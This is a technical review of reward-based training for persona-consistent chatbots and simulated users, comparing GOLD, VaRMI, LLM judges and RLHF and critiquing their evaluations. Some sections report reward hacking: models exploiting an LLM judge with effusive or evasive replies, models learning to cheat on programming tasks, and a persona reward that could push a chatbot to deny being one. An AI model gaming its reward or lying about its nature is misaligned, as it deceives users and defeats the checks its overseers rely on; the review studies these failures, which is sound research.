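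### A good reply that the chatbot finds unlikely

The two methods differ most on good replies that the chatbot would seldom give. As in the salesman example, training moves a word's raw score by the reward times $(1-p)$, where $p$ is the word's probability, and now the importance weight multiplies this as well:

| Probability of the word | Good reply, GOLD | Good reply, VaRMI | Bad reply, both methods | Bad reply, no weighting |
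|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | +0.01 | +0.99 | −0.01 | −0.99 |
| 0.50 | +0.25 | +0.50 | −0.25 | −0.50 |
| 0.90 | +0.09 | +0.10 | −0.09 | −0.10 |

If a good reply contains a word with a probability of 1%, VaRMI pushes up that word's probability a hundred times as hard as GOLD does. Words that express a persona are often unlikely, such as "hunt" after "i like to". In practice the gap is smaller because Shea and Yu, like Pang and He, set a small minimum for the weights. A minimum of 0.1, one of the values Pang and He tried, would reduce the gap to about tenfold.

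GOLD also gives unlikely words less weight than importance weighting calls for. Suppose people and the chatbot both use a word 1% of the time. The true ratio of the two probabilities is 1, which is VaRMI's weight, but GOLD's weight is 0.01. VaRMI's weight is wrong when the chatbot has not learned to talk as people do, or when later training has changed how it talks.

For bad replies, the weight shrinks the training update as a word becomes less likely. Without it, the update is strongest against words the chatbot has almost stopped using. Le Roux and colleagues avoided the collapse on maths problems with nearly the same scheme as VaRMI, giving good solutions a weight of 1 and bad ones a weight that falls as they become less likely. They also proved that unless the weight for bad solutions can fall to zero, training can eventually ruin the model. The minimum weight in Shea and Yu's training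 may therefore have left some risk, but it probably didn't matter over only four passes through the data at a very low learning rate.

Pang and He deliberately favoured likely words. They worked mainly on summaries, translations and questions about a text, where one good output is enough. GOLD raised the BLEU score of one of their question-writing models from 14.2 to 16.1, but its perplexity rose from 29 to 158 because it gave low probability to many of the words people used. Wu, Zhou and colleagues later applied the same kind of weighting to maths training in *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025). One small model's average score rose from 15.9 to 31.6, compared with 18.0 after ordinary supervised training.

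Probability weighting can work very well, but it depends on what the unlikely words are. *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) points out that an unlikely word in the training data may be valuable new information or just noise. In a persona chat, such words are often informative. Pang and He warned that in open-ended dialogue GOLD might train a model to favour one common response, and suggested an extra reward for specific replies.

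Shea and Yu argue for VaRMI mainly because its weights are less noisy. They measured the coefficient of variation of the weights (the standard deviation divided by the mean), which averaged 3.81 for GOLD and 1.91 for VaRMI. But about half of the sampled replies were good ones, whose weight under VaRMI is always 1, so the average had to fall by about half. Setting every weight to 1 would reduce the variation to zero, but it would also remove the limit on how much bad replies affect training. The lower variation therefore does not show that VaRMI leads to a better chatbot.

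### Fewer contradictions at the top of the list

Shea and Yu tested the models on 542 conversations from Welleck and colleagues' ranking test. For each conversation, a model ranks 31 candidate replies: the human's own, ten that agree with the persona, ten that contradict it and ten others. The table gives the share of conversations in which each kind of reply ranked first.

| Model | Human's reply | Another consistent reply | Unrelated reply | Contradictory reply |
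|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot 3 | 26.6% | 29.5% | 13.3% | 30.6% |
| Online reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 30.4% | 10.9% | 31.2% |
| GOLD | 37.5% | 37.3% | 5.4% | 19.9% |
| VaRMI | 37.6% | 37.6% | 4.4% | 20.3% |

Both offline methods cut top-ranked contradictions by about a third, a statistically significant improvement, and did not differ significantly from each other. However, the test labels come from the same procedure as the training rewards, so the models may have learned some of its mistakes. Some of the candidates also come from PersonaChat's training conversations, so the models may have seen them with a reward attached.

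The test also cannot detect persona over-expression. The human's reply always states a persona fact, so a model is never penalized for preferring persona talk to a greeting or a question. In the table, fewer replies unrelated to the persona count as an improvement, but in a real conversation such a reply is often the best one.

The online baseline was Shea and Yu's version of RCDG, applied to BlenderBot 3. Its failure to improve is weak evidence against RCDG because they changed both judges. They left out the naturalness judge, which had also improved consistency in Song and colleagues' tests, and trained the consistency judge on a general NLI dataset instead of Dialogue NLI. They do not report how well the consistency judge performed on persona sentences. A fair comparison of online and offline training would use both of RCDG's original judges.

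Shea and Yu also report no comparison with supervised training on the good replies alone. VaRMI treats good replies the same way supervised training does, so this comparison would have isolated the effect of penalising the bad ones. The losses on 5,000 held-out conversations suggest that the penalty had a large effect. Under VaRMI, the loss on bad replies nearly doubled, while the loss on good ones fell much less. GOLD increased the loss on both, though more on the bad ones, so the model trained with it became worse at predicting even the consistent replies that people gave.

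### Ninety people talk to the chatbots

The ranking test did not distinguish GOLD from VaRMI, but people noticed a difference. Song, Liu, Mesgar, Xu and their colleagues had all asked judges to rate written replies. Shea and Yu instead had 90 people, mostly college students, talk to a chatbot for at least seven turns, with 30 people trying each system. Participants then saw the chatbot's persona and rated, from 1 to 5, the quality of the conversation and how well the chatbot had represented its persona. Standard deviations are in brackets.

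| Model | Quality | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot 3 | 3.20 (1.03) | 3.67 (1.32) |
| GOLD | 2.77 (1.17) | 4.30 (0.84) |
| VaRMI | 3.33 (0.99) | 3.97 (1.01) |

GOLD made the chatbot more consistent but less pleasant to talk to. VaRMI scored higher than the original model on both measures, which suggests that improving consistency doesn't have to make conversation worse.

With 30 people per system, only GOLD's gain in consistency is clearly more than chance. Its drop in quality is less certain because, given the spread of the ratings, two equally good chatbots would differ by this much about one time in seven. VaRMI's gains of 0.13 for quality and 0.30 for consistency could easily be due to chance.

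Shea and Yu report that VaRMI's gains are significant after a statistical adjustment for harsh and generous raters. The adjusted quality scores, 3.18 and 3.35, differ by less than the uncertainty in either one, which is more than 0.25. In the significance test, they appear to have treated that uncertainty as the spread of individual ratings, which would make the evidence look several times stronger than it is. Each person also rated only one conversation, so no adjustment can separate a rater's generosity from the quality of the conversation.

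People's comments are better evidence that GOLD harmed the conversation. Several said the GOLD chatbot ignored what they had just said and talked about its persona instead, and some found the conversation almost scripted. The other chatbots also received these complaints, but fewer. Only the original BlenderBot 3 received several complaints that it didn't represent its persona enough.

These comments also cast doubt on the consistency score. A chatbot can represent its persona badly by contradicting it or by hardly mentioning it, and the survey question does not distinguish between them. Someone who has just read the five facts can easily give a high score to a chatbot that recited all five. GOLD's 4.30 may therefore partly reflect the recitation that people disliked. Shea and Yu raise a similar concern and suggest that the ideal score may be closer to VaRMI's.

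### Going to confession over pizza

In one published conversation, the GOLD chatbot plays a children's nurse and devout Catholic who likes purple, pizza and the television series One Tree Hill. It mentions all five facts in the three turns after its greeting. The person asks how often it goes to confession, and it answers, "Every time i eat pizza". Asked whether it feels guilty about the pizza, it says it loves pizza too much for that. Asked what it does confess, it says that it loves pizza so much. When the person objects that it doesn't understand confession, it apologises and asks whether the person likes pizza.

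The chatbot mentions pizza in six of its nine turns. Its sentences are mostly grammatical, and nothing it says contradicts its persona. This is persona over-expression, the self-absorbed talk that Xu and colleagues had complained about. It occurred even though training involved neither a classifier to exploit nor live conversations in which the chatbot could learn to exploit one.

The choice of training data is a likely cause. Shea and Yu had dropped the neutral replies, so every reply with a reward of +1 contains something about the persona. A chatbot trained on this data can learn that talking about its persona is rewarded, but it gets no examples of when to stop. GOLD may have made this worse by favouring words the chatbot already gave a high probability, which probably include "pizza" when the persona mentions pizza. Nobody has tested this explanation, but a simple test would be to put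 the neutral replies back with a small positive reward.

GOLD cannot be the whole explanation, because the VaRMI chatbot did the same thing in another conversation. Its persona loved ice cream, and it kept returning to the subject until the person pointed out that they had never mentioned ice cream. It promised to be more careful, but when the person then asked what colour to wear to a party, it replied, "What color is the ice cream?" When asked for the name of a park, even the original BlenderBot 3 said it didn't know and added that it loved meat. Supervised training had therefore already produced some of this behaviour. Shea and Yu published only two conversations per system, too few to tell how much each method added.

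The pizza replies resemble reward hacking in that they would score well on persona consistency but were not what the designers wanted. However, the chatbot was never rewarded for them, because it wrote nothing during training. It carried a pattern over from the labelled replies to new conversations. Learning offline also makes such habits harder to correct. In live training, a bad habit appears in the chatbot's samples, where a judge that checks relevance can penalise it. The fixed dataset of human replies included none that confessed to eating pizza, so the training could not correct the habit. Shea and Yu acknowledge that their set of examples is fixed and that adding to it would mean collecting more conversations or generating them with a language model.

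They also warn that the reward can encourage a chatbot to lie about being one. The personas describe people, so a chatbot that admits to being one will almost certainly contradict its persona. For example, "i am a chatbot" would probably contradict "i work as a registered nurse" by Dialogue NLI's broad standard. Shea and Yu did not measure how often their chatbots denied being machines, but they told all participants in advance that they would be talking to a chatbot.

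## A language model as the judge of persona consistency

Unlike Shea and Yu's work, *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) trains the model on newly generated conversations and uses a large language model as the judge instead of an NLI classifier. This judge can compare a line of dialogue with a whole page of biography, and nobody has to label training pairs for it.

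Abdulhai and colleagues' model simulates people so that other programs can practise on them. Training a tutoring or counselling chatbot takes thousands of conversations with students or patients, and simulated ones cost little. But simulated patients with depression often recover after a few kind words. Abdulhai and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which makes models helpful and cheerful, makes such roles harder for them to play. Simulated students can also be too easily persuaded. In Wan and colleagues' experiments, a teaching model could talk them into a learning style that was easier to teach.

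The simulated person is a chat partner with a long life story, a student with one of 27 learning styles, or a patient with one of 100 conditions, such as severe imposter syndrome. A frozen language model plays the other speaker.

### Three measures of consistency

Let $J(x, y)$ be 1 if the judge finds line $y$ consistent with text $x$, and 0 if not. For a speaker with persona $P$ and lines $r_1, \dots, r_T$, prompt-to-line consistency is the share of lines that agree with the persona:

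$$C_{\text{prompt}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} J(P, r_t)$$

Line-to-line consistency compares each line with the speaker's earlier ones:

$$C_{\text{line}} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=2}^{T}\,\min_{i<t} J(r_i, r_t)$$

The measure takes the minimum score, so a conflict with any earlier line counts in full. The judge does not receive the persona, so a speaker who names the wrong home town in the first line and sticks to it gets a perfect score. Abdulhai and colleagues think this is why two of their untrained models scored higher on this measure in longer conversations while the models' agreement with the persona fell.

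For question-and-answer consistency, the judge writes five multiple-choice questions about the persona. The speaker's model answers them at every turn, and the judge compares each answer $\hat{a}_{t,k}$ with the correct one, $a_k$:

$$C_{\text{Q\&A}} = \frac{1}{5T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{k=1}^{5} J(a_k, \hat{a}_{t,k})$$

The model has the persona in its input when it answers a question, so it can answer correctly even if it said the opposite earlier in the conversation.

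The paper uses only prompt-to-line consistency as the training reward, and it reports that measure after training. The other two measures appear only in comparisons of untrained models.

### One verdict per line

The judge is a Llama 3.1 model with 70 billion parameters. It receives the persona and a single line, without the rest of the conversation, and writes one sentence of reasoning followed by yes or no. The verdict becomes the reward for that turn.

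Abdulhai and colleagues trained a Llama model with eight billion parameters using Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a policy gradient method with a critic and a limit on each update. PPO compares a word's current probability with its probability when the model sampled the reply, and stops reinforcing the change once the ratio leaves a narrow band around 1. With a typical band of 0.8 to 1.2, a sample that raises a word's probability from 0.10 stops raising it beyond 0.12. Many small updates can still add up to a large drift. A KL penalty can limit this drift, but the paper does not mention using one, although the training software supports it.

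A judge that checks each line in isolation misses some contradictions. In one published conversation, the persona is Ethan, who works on sustainability for a brewery in Wisconsin. The model, playing Ethan, says he comes from the Pacific Northwest and works in search and rescue, then describes rescuing a hiker from a cliff. The judge marks both lines as contradictions. The next three lines continue the invented career but mention only a non-profit and its work with communities. The judge passes all three, so the conversation scores 0.6.

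The judge also makes more obvious mistakes. It gave one simulated student a score of 0.4, although in its reasoning it approved all five of the student's lines. It was supposed to answer "yes" for a contradiction, and it seems to have mixed up "yes" and "no".

### Large gains, by the judge's own count

Abdulhai and colleagues compared PPO with supervised training on about 39,000 lines of dialogue that three small language models had generated. They also tried Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), an offline method that learns from recorded lines marked as good or bad. The same judge marked the lines. KTO and PPO started from the supervised model. The table gives prompt-to-line consistency.

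| Role | Before training | Supervised | KTO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat partner | 0.619 | 0.980 | 0.968 | 0.981 |
| Student | 0.824 | 0.826 | 0.585 | 0.994 |
| Patient | 0.657 | 0.561 | 0.339 | 0.904 |

According to the abstract, inconsistency fell by over 55%. In this table, the share of inconsistent lines fell by 95% for the chat partner, 97% for the student and 72% for the patient. The abstract's figure probably comes from the chat partner's score, which rose by 58.5%.

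Reinforcement learning added little for the chat partner, because supervised training had already raised consistency to 0.980. Imitating the other two models that supplied the training conversations helped, since they were more consistent in this role than Llama. For the student and the patient, PPO improved consistency greatly, while KTO left the model less consistent than before any training. The paper does not explain why. Shea and Yu's success with labelled replies evidently does not extend to every offline method.

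The same judge supplied the reward and produced these scores, and the test conversations reused existing personas. Human raters assessed 30 lines from the trained models. The paper reports that they confirmed the improvement but gives no separate figures for their ratings.

### Agreement with people who disagree

Whether the scores can be trusted therefore depends on how well the judge matches human opinion. Human raters read the persona, the conversation so far and one line, then rated the line's consistency from 1 to 6. Abdulhai and colleagues counted ratings of 4 and above as consistent.

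| Role | Judge agrees with people (prompt-to-line) | People agree with each other |
|---|---|---|
| Chat partner | 74.6% | 71.3% |
| Student | 90.0% | 70.8% |
| Patient | 88.2% | 74.9% |

In the paper's tables, the judge's average agreement with people across all three measures is 80.0%, and people's agreement with each other is 72.9%. The text gives these figures as 76.7% and 69.2%. The judge's figure is higher in both cases, and Abdulhai and colleagues conclude that the judge is more reliable than human raters.

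That conclusion is too strong. They describe comparing the judge with the human consensus, which is steadier than any one rater. A typical rater might also agree with the consensus more often than with another individual. Agreement among people was weak after correcting for chance, with a kappa of 0.21 to 0.26 for the three roles, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Most of the rated lines also came from models not yet trained against this judge. Nie and colleagues' contradiction detector also looked accurate at first, but less so once they used it to select replies.

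### What nobody measured

Song and colleagues' reward favoured persona facts over neutral remarks. A correct language-model judge gives both a score of 1, since neither contradicts the persona. A speaker can therefore earn full marks by thanking its partner and praising whatever the partner said. It can also do so by restating its persona, because the judge looks for lines whose intention fits the background.

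Another published conversation shows how little a speaker needs to do to score a perfect 1.0. Anaís is a social work student in Chicago who enjoys street art, yoga, Neruda and cooking. In five turns she makes essentially the same remark about food bringing cultures together, and she twice thanks her partner for his interest in her story. In a third conversation, the speaker copies her partner's sentences nearly word for word. The judge lowers her score only because the copied sentences place her in the wrong city.

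The reward has no term for repetition, relevance or variety. The instructions to the speakers include some safeguards: the chat partner should share details as well as ask questions, the patient should not recite the background, and lines should be short. Ignoring these instructions does not affect the model's score.

Abdulhai and colleagues did not measure repetition, persona over-expression or the share of bland replies after training. On AlpacaEval 2, a test of following instructions, the trained model won 21.8% of its comparisons, against 22.9% before training, so it kept its general ability. They also had GPT-4o mini grade ten conversations per role on qualities such as engagement. The chat partner scored 96% for coherence and 72% for informativeness. The patient scored 50% for coherence, 35% for informativeness and 40% for adapting to the conversation. There are no grades for the untrained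 model, so it is unclear whether the reward caused the patient's low scores.

It may have contributed. Before training, Llama's conversations were more varied than Mistral's and scored lower for consistency, and Abdulhai and colleagues suggest a trade-off between richness and stability.

The reward may also discourage reasonable changes in a persona. Henry, a simulated patient who works as a construction manager, hides his feelings behind jokes. After four rounds of patient questioning by the therapist, he admits he is afraid people will find out that he is less composed than he pretends. A therapist would probably call this progress, but the judge marks it as a contradiction. Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that their method may penalise such justified changes. This is a serious flaw in a patient meant to train therapists, because a therapist model cannot learn what helps if the patient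 never responds to help.

### What a stronger base model fixed

Abdulhai and colleagues also tested two larger models without any consistency training, on a sample of 30 conversations.

| Role | Llama 8B, untrained | Llama 70B, untrained | Qwen3 32B, untrained | Llama 8B with PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat partner | 0.619 | 0.974 | 0.989 | 0.981 |
| Student | 0.824 | 0.946 | 0.973 | 0.994 |
| Patient | 0.657 | 0.639 | 0.459 | 0.904 |

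In ordinary chat, the setting closest to PersonaChat, using a larger model nearly eliminated the persona inconsistency that earlier systems had tried to fix with rewards. It did not make the simulated patient any more consistent. A more capable model is better at keeping track of facts such as a home town, but staying depressed while a therapist is being kind conflicts with what these models learned from human feedback. The 70-billion-parameter model judged its own lines, which may have raised its scores, but it still scored low as a patient.

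### What a stronger judge fixed

The clearest evidence of models exploiting a language-model judge comes from an experiment without personas. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) trained a small model to continue everyday conversations. Another copy of the same model compared each reply with what a person had really said and gave it up to 2 points in total for similarity in meaning and completeness. Human annotators then chose between the model's reply and the real one.

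| Training | Judge's score | Mean log probability of real replies | Win rate against real replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | −3.56 | 36.5% |
| Supervised | – | −1.72 | 47.3% |
| Judge's reward | about 1.4 | −4.4 | 0% |
| Judge's reward, reasoning before replying | about 1.8 | −10.2 | 0% |

The version that earned the most reward was the worst at predicting people, and its replies were long and effusive. Other tricks included asking needless clarifying questions, repeating the previous turn, and offering several alternative replies in brackets. Gandhi and colleagues filtered out some of these and added a reward for length control, but the model learned new ones. When they instead rewarded the reasoning for making the real human reply more probable, the win rate rose to 49.8%, so reasoning was harmful only when combined with the judge.

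The same tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model that the researchers could not afford to use for training. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because training had optimized the replies for a different judge, and a model trained against Opus might have learned to exploit weaknesses specific to Opus.

A strong judge also cannot resolve a conflict between two of the designers' goals. *MOA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to score role-play replies for basic dialogue, persona knowledge and style. Long, structured answers did well on knowledge but did not sound like the character. A model trained on the style score alone scored 0.35 on a test of putting the right instruction first, compared with 0.88 after supervised training and 0.90 after training on all three scores. A standard method that added the scores together lowered the average on PersonaGym,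 a role-play benchmark marked out of 5, from 4.58 to 4.34.

Liao and colleagues address this by giving most weight at each step to whichever score is improving fastest relative to its recent trend, and ignoring replies that do well only on the other scores. Together with written reasoning and one GPT-4o reply in every group of 16, this raised the average to 4.75. GPT-4o also graded the benchmark, but Claude, grading the same benchmark, rated the trained model level with GPT-4o.

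Noise in the judge's scores can also train the model to prefer one reply over others that are equally good. The standard method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples several replies to one message and calculates each reply's advantage by subtracting the group's mean score and dividing by the standard deviation. Suppose four equally good replies score 0.78, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.82 because of noise. The last reply gets an advantage of +1.41, the same as if the scores had been 0.1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9.

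Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025) reduced this noise in *CPO* by having the judge score the whole group of replies side by side. This raised the scores' correlation with human ratings by 15% to 25%, depending on the judge. They also penalized overlong replies to prevent reward hacking. The benefit to the finished model was modest. On the CharacterEval benchmark, one seven-billion-parameter model scored 3.29 after supervised training, 3.30 with GRPO and 3.36 with CPO.

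A reward for good character does not stop a model from exploiting other rewards. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) describes models trained to follow a written character description, with a language model as the judge. The researchers then trained these models on programming tasks that rewarded cheating. On one set of impossible tasks, a model without character training went from cheating in 3% of cases to 38%, and the character-trained models learned to cheat there too. Devoting about a quarter of each training step to the character reward did not reduce the cheating. But on short written tasks unlike the programming ones, the character-trained models cheated about half as often as the model without character training.

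## The systems compared: what was scored, what failed and how good the evidence is

The table compares eight systems that trained a speaker on a persona reward.

| System | What the judge scored | What the reward changed | What protected the language | Main failure | How people evaluated it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bao and colleagues, 2019 | New persona facts from either speaker; coherence | The choice of fact | Frozen generator | A sample speaker contradicts her persona | Compared simulated conversations |
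| Song and colleagues, 2020 | Entailment minus contradiction; naturalness | The generator | Naturalness judge, supervised updates | Unstable training; worse language without the naturalness judge | Rated 100 replies per system |
| Liu and colleagues, 2020 | Fit between each speaker's words and persona; style; coherence | The generator | Style score, very small updates | Repeating cycles, redundant questions | Rated 200 replies |
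| Mesgar and colleagues, 2021 | Average entailment; topic; fluency; repetition | The generator | Fluency and repetition scores | Repeated persona words under the consistency reward alone | Labelled 100 replies |
| Xu and colleagues, 2022 | Persona concepts covered; common ground; coherence; fluency | The generator | Fluency score, early stopping | Rambling, then a question in nearly every reply | Rated 384 replies |
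| Lu and colleagues, 2022 | Relevance of a reply to a guessed persona | The guessing and reply models | Small rewards | Replies that copy the partner's life | Compared replies |
| Shea and Yu, 2023 | Labels on recorded replies | The chatbot | Human-written training replies | Persona over-expression | Talked to the chatbot |
| Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025 | Whether a line fits the persona | The simulated speaker | PPO's limit on each update | Penalties for justified change | Rated 30 lines |

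Every group that let the reward change the wording also had some way of protecting it.

### Four causes of failure

When Mesgar and colleagues trained their chatbot on consistency alone, one copy, playing an aircraft mechanic, answered its partner's "sounds cool" with "i also fix airplanes. i also fix airplanes" and continued in the same way. The NLI classifier correctly labelled this as consistent with the persona, but the reward had no term for relevance or repetition. The chatbot that could only say "hunting" came from the same training. In that case the classifier probably also mislabelled the output, because a noun repeated five times isn't a statement.

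| Cause | How to recognise it | Example | Remedy that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reward omits a quality | The reward rises and the judge is right, but the replies are bad in another way | The aircraft mechanic | Score the missing quality, or penalise drift from the original model |
| The judge makes mistakes | The reward rises and the judge is wrong | "hunting" five times | Train the judge on the chatbot's own replies, or give it the input it lacks |
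| Training is unstable | The reward falls or swings while the language breaks down | RCDG without supervised updates | Supervised updates, a baseline or critic, smaller steps |
| The objective is wrong even when met | The reward rises, the judge is right and each reply is acceptable, but the conversation is tiresome | A persona fact or a question in every turn | Aim for the human rate, or reward only new information |

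These remedies address different failures. A fluency score won't help if the judge misclassifies a contradiction as agreement, because contradictions can be fluent. The aircraft mechanic's replies wouldn't improve with a more accurate judge, since everything he says is true. A penalty for drift covers more cases than most remedies, but it also preserves the original model's faults.

After Mesgar and colleagues trained their model on the full reward, some replies that had been consistent became contradictory. They suggest that the classifier may have misjudged these replies, or that high scores for topic and fluency may have outweighed a correct penalty. Fixing the first problem would require a better classifier, while fixing the second would require different weights. The four sub-reward scores for these replies would probably show which explanation is right, but the paper does not report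 them.

Mesgar and colleagues also trained the same model with plain REINFORCE and with their actor-critic method, leaving all other settings unchanged. With the critic, the reward rose faster and fluctuated less. A critic is a good remedy for instability, but it only makes training better at producing whatever behaviour is rewarded. If reciting the persona is rewarded, the chatbot may just learn to do that sooner.

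A wrong objective is the hardest of these problems to detect by scoring replies one at a time. For example, Song and colleagues' consistency reward favours a persona fact in every reply, although people stated one in only about 48% of theirs. If $q$ is the share of the chatbot's replies that state a persona fact, a reward of $-(q - 0.48)^2$ would be highest at the human rate. However, the program would have to compute this reward over a batch of replies, and it would not ensure that the chatbot stated persona facts at the right moments. The naturalness judge pushes in the same direction, while Bao and colleagues' coverage reward limits repeated facts. Xu and colleagues stopped training early, which avoids the worst of the problem but does not change the objective.

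### Evaluations that favoured the systems

Mesgar et al. and Abdulhai et al. measured consistency with the same judge that supplied the reward. Song et al. used a judge trained on the same data as their reward judge. These scores are mainly evidence that training raised the reward.

Human ratings can avoid this problem, but only if the rating instructions don't repeat the reward's criteria. Mesgar and colleagues' judges could label a reply consistent only if it was relevant to a persona fact and contradicted neither the persona nor the earlier conversation. A sensible answer about something else counted as neutral, so the 9-point rise in consistent replies partly reflects more mentions of the persona. The top marks on the scales used by Liu and colleagues and by Xu and colleagues had the same bias. Song and colleagues' quality scale was fairer, because any relevant and informative reply could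 earn full marks.

Mesgar and colleagues' judges found many more contradictions than the classifier did, partly because they were instructed to count contradictions of the conversation as well as of the persona. The classifier never received the conversation.

Mesgar, Liu, Xu and their colleagues each report that reinforcement learning raised F1 by less than one point, while two versions of the same supervised baseline, TransferTransfo, differ by about two points. Liu and colleagues list an F1 of 19.09 for it, but Mesgar and colleagues' copy scored 17.06 on the same benchmark. Reinforcement learning raised the copy's score to 17.78, still below the supervised score that Liu and colleagues list. Differences in how the two groups generated replies may explain the gap between the baselines.

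Mesgar and colleagues tried 30 combinations of reward weights when tuning on F1, and the results look noisy. With only the consistency and fluency rewards, F1 was 16.37 at weights of 0.70 and 0.30, 19.90 at 0.65 and 0.35, and 16.98 at 0.60 and 0.40. It is hard to see why such small changes in weight would affect F1 this much. Even if all 30 combinations were equally good, the best would score about two standard deviations above average by chance. The final comparison used other conversations, so this luck does not inflate the reported gain, but the chosen weights may be no better than many of the rejected ones.

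Xu and colleagues report all their results on PersonaChat's development set, and they don't say which conversations they used to decide when to stop training. If they used the development set for that too, the reported F1 is somewhat too high.

The human studies were also small. Xu and colleagues' 384 replies per system came from 50 conversations, and replies from the same conversation tend to be similar in quality. With 30 people per system, Shea and Yu's study could reliably detect only differences of about 0.7 or more on its five-point scales. VaRMI's lead in quality was 0.13, and confirming a gain of that size would take roughly 900 people per system.

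Shea and Yu could have recruited more participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdworking site, but avoided it because many workers in their earlier studies there had been disengaged and some had not written fluent English. This is a reason for some caution about the other groups' crowdsourced ratings. Shea and Yu asked four survey questions but report the answers to only two, explaining that the others were redundant or showed no significant differences.

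Finally, the conversations were short. Liu's and Xu's teams trained on only three turns per speaker, and Shea and Yu's participants often stopped at seven. A chatbot with five facts could mention a new one in each of five turns and seem merely talkative, but by the sixth it would have to repeat itself. A longer test would therefore expose over-expression much more clearly.

### Would an uninformative reward have worked as well?

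A machine translation study raises a more basic doubt about whether gains from reinforcement learning come from what the reward measures. In *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019) trained a German-to-English translator by policy gradient on BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation. Its BLEU score rose from 30.31 to 30.73. When they repeated the training with a reward of 1 for every output, the score rose to 30.72.

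Choshen and colleagues suspect that training had mostly made the model's likely words likelier, which they call the peakiness effect. Suppose one word has a probability of 0.7, the only other word has 0.3, and every sample gets a reward of 1. Under the update rule from the salesman example, sampling the first word raises its probability to 0.81, and sampling the second lowers the first word's probability to 0.37. The average change in the raw scores is zero, because the rarer update is larger. But seven in ten updates favour the first word, and most contexts come up only a few times in training, so the larger update that would lower its probability often never happens.

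They also simulated how far training could raise the right word's rank. It became the most likely word within 100,000 steps only if it started second. In the salesman example, "40" starts third, behind "50" and "forty". If the simulations carry over to chatbots, reinforcement learning mostly promotes words that the supervised model already ranked near the top.

Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021), in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, found that the reward matters more than this. When they adapted a translator to a new kind of text, BLEU rose from 20.35 to 22.62 with an informative reward, and to 24.53 when they also subtracted the average reward as a baseline. A constant reward added about 0.1 at best. But on text like the model's original training data, even their best method gained only about half a point. The persona systems are closer to this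 second case, since most of them were trained on PersonaChat first and then by reinforcement learning on its personas. Their small gains in F1 and BLEU are therefore the results most open to Choshen and colleagues' doubt. People may not notice such gains either. *Neural Machine Translation* (2019), a survey, cites a system whose BLEU gains from reinforcement learning did not show up in human evaluation.

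Among the persona papers, Mesgar and colleagues' runs with a single sub-reward answer the doubt best. The percentages come from their automatic measures.

| Only reward | Repeated words | Consistent | Contradictory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona consistency | 36.2% | 34.0% | 1.4% |
| Similarity to the partner's message | 13.4% | 12.2% | 1.4% |
| Fluency | 12.2% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| Little repetition | 1.6% | 3.5% | 0.6% |

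Of the four versions, the one rewarded for consistency was the most consistent, and the one rewarded for avoiding repetition repeated itself least. An effect that did not depend on the reward would have moved all four in the same direction, so the reward clearly influenced the chatbot's behaviour. These results do not show that the reward caused the gain in F1.

Mesgar and colleagues also report a run with all four reward weights set to zero, the closest these papers come to testing a constant reward. Its F1 was 2.04, far below a working chatbot's, and they do not explain why. With no reward, each update depends only on the critic's prediction. If those predictions were positive at first, training would have lowered the probability of every sampled word until the critic learned to predict zero, which might have ruined the model. The result is too odd to use as evidence for either side.

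Song and colleagues' comparison of judges partly resolves the doubt. With the same training procedure, the consistency judge alone reduced contradictions far more than the naturalness judge alone. But it also reduced variety, as peakiness would, and that loss might itself explain the fall in contradictions. Peakiness explains less convincingly why more replies followed from the persona.

Liu and colleagues subtracted the average reward of each batch, so a constant reward would have produced no update. Xu and colleagues rescaled their rewards so about half were negative, which has much the same effect. Both groups also report a run with only a fluency reward, which raised F1 by 0.18 for P2 Bot and 0.03 for COSPLAY. Self-play alone evidently achieved little, and most of the gain depended on the persona rewards.

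Shea and Yu did not train with shuffled labels. Their losses on held-out replies still suggest that the labels mattered, because VaRMI made contradictory replies much less likely and consistent ones slightly more likely. An uninformative reward would hardly have separated the two. Abdulhai and colleagues compared different ways of training on the same judge's verdicts, but this comparison does not test whether the content of the verdicts mattered.

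None of these comparisons shows whether it mattered that the reward used the speaker's own persona. One could test this by scoring each of P2 Bot's replies against a stranger's persona and keeping everything else the same. If F1 rose just as much, the original gain would have come from teaching the chatbot to talk about personal matters in general.

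## What chatbots trained on human feedback repeated, and what was new

The persona researchers decided in advance what a good reply should do, then wrote a formula or trained a classifier to score it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare the model's outputs, and a second model learns from their choices how to score replies. Because people can consider fluency, relevance and truth together, RLHF avoided some of the failures caused by the persona systems' incomplete rewards, but others came back in a new form.

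### RLHF in three steps

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, used RLHF to train models that summarise posts from the website Reddit. In the first step, hired labellers read a post and choose the better of two summaries. In the second, a reward model learns to predict their choices. It gives each summary $y$ of a post $x$ a score $r(x,y)$, and training lowers the loss

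$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_{\text{better}}) - r(x, y_{\text{worse}})\big)$$

The function $\sigma$ turns the difference between two scores into a probability. If the scores are equal, the reward model gives each summary a 50% chance of being the labeller's choice. If they differ by 1, it gives the higher-scoring summary a 73% chance.

In the third step, PPO trains the summarising model to increase its score minus a KL penalty for diverging from the initial supervised model. The researchers can then collect comparisons of the new model's summaries and repeat the process.

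The gains were larger than any the persona systems had achieved. Labellers preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model about ten times larger. Some of the improvement came from longer summaries, but after a correction for length, labellers still preferred those from the largest feedback-trained model about 65% of the time.

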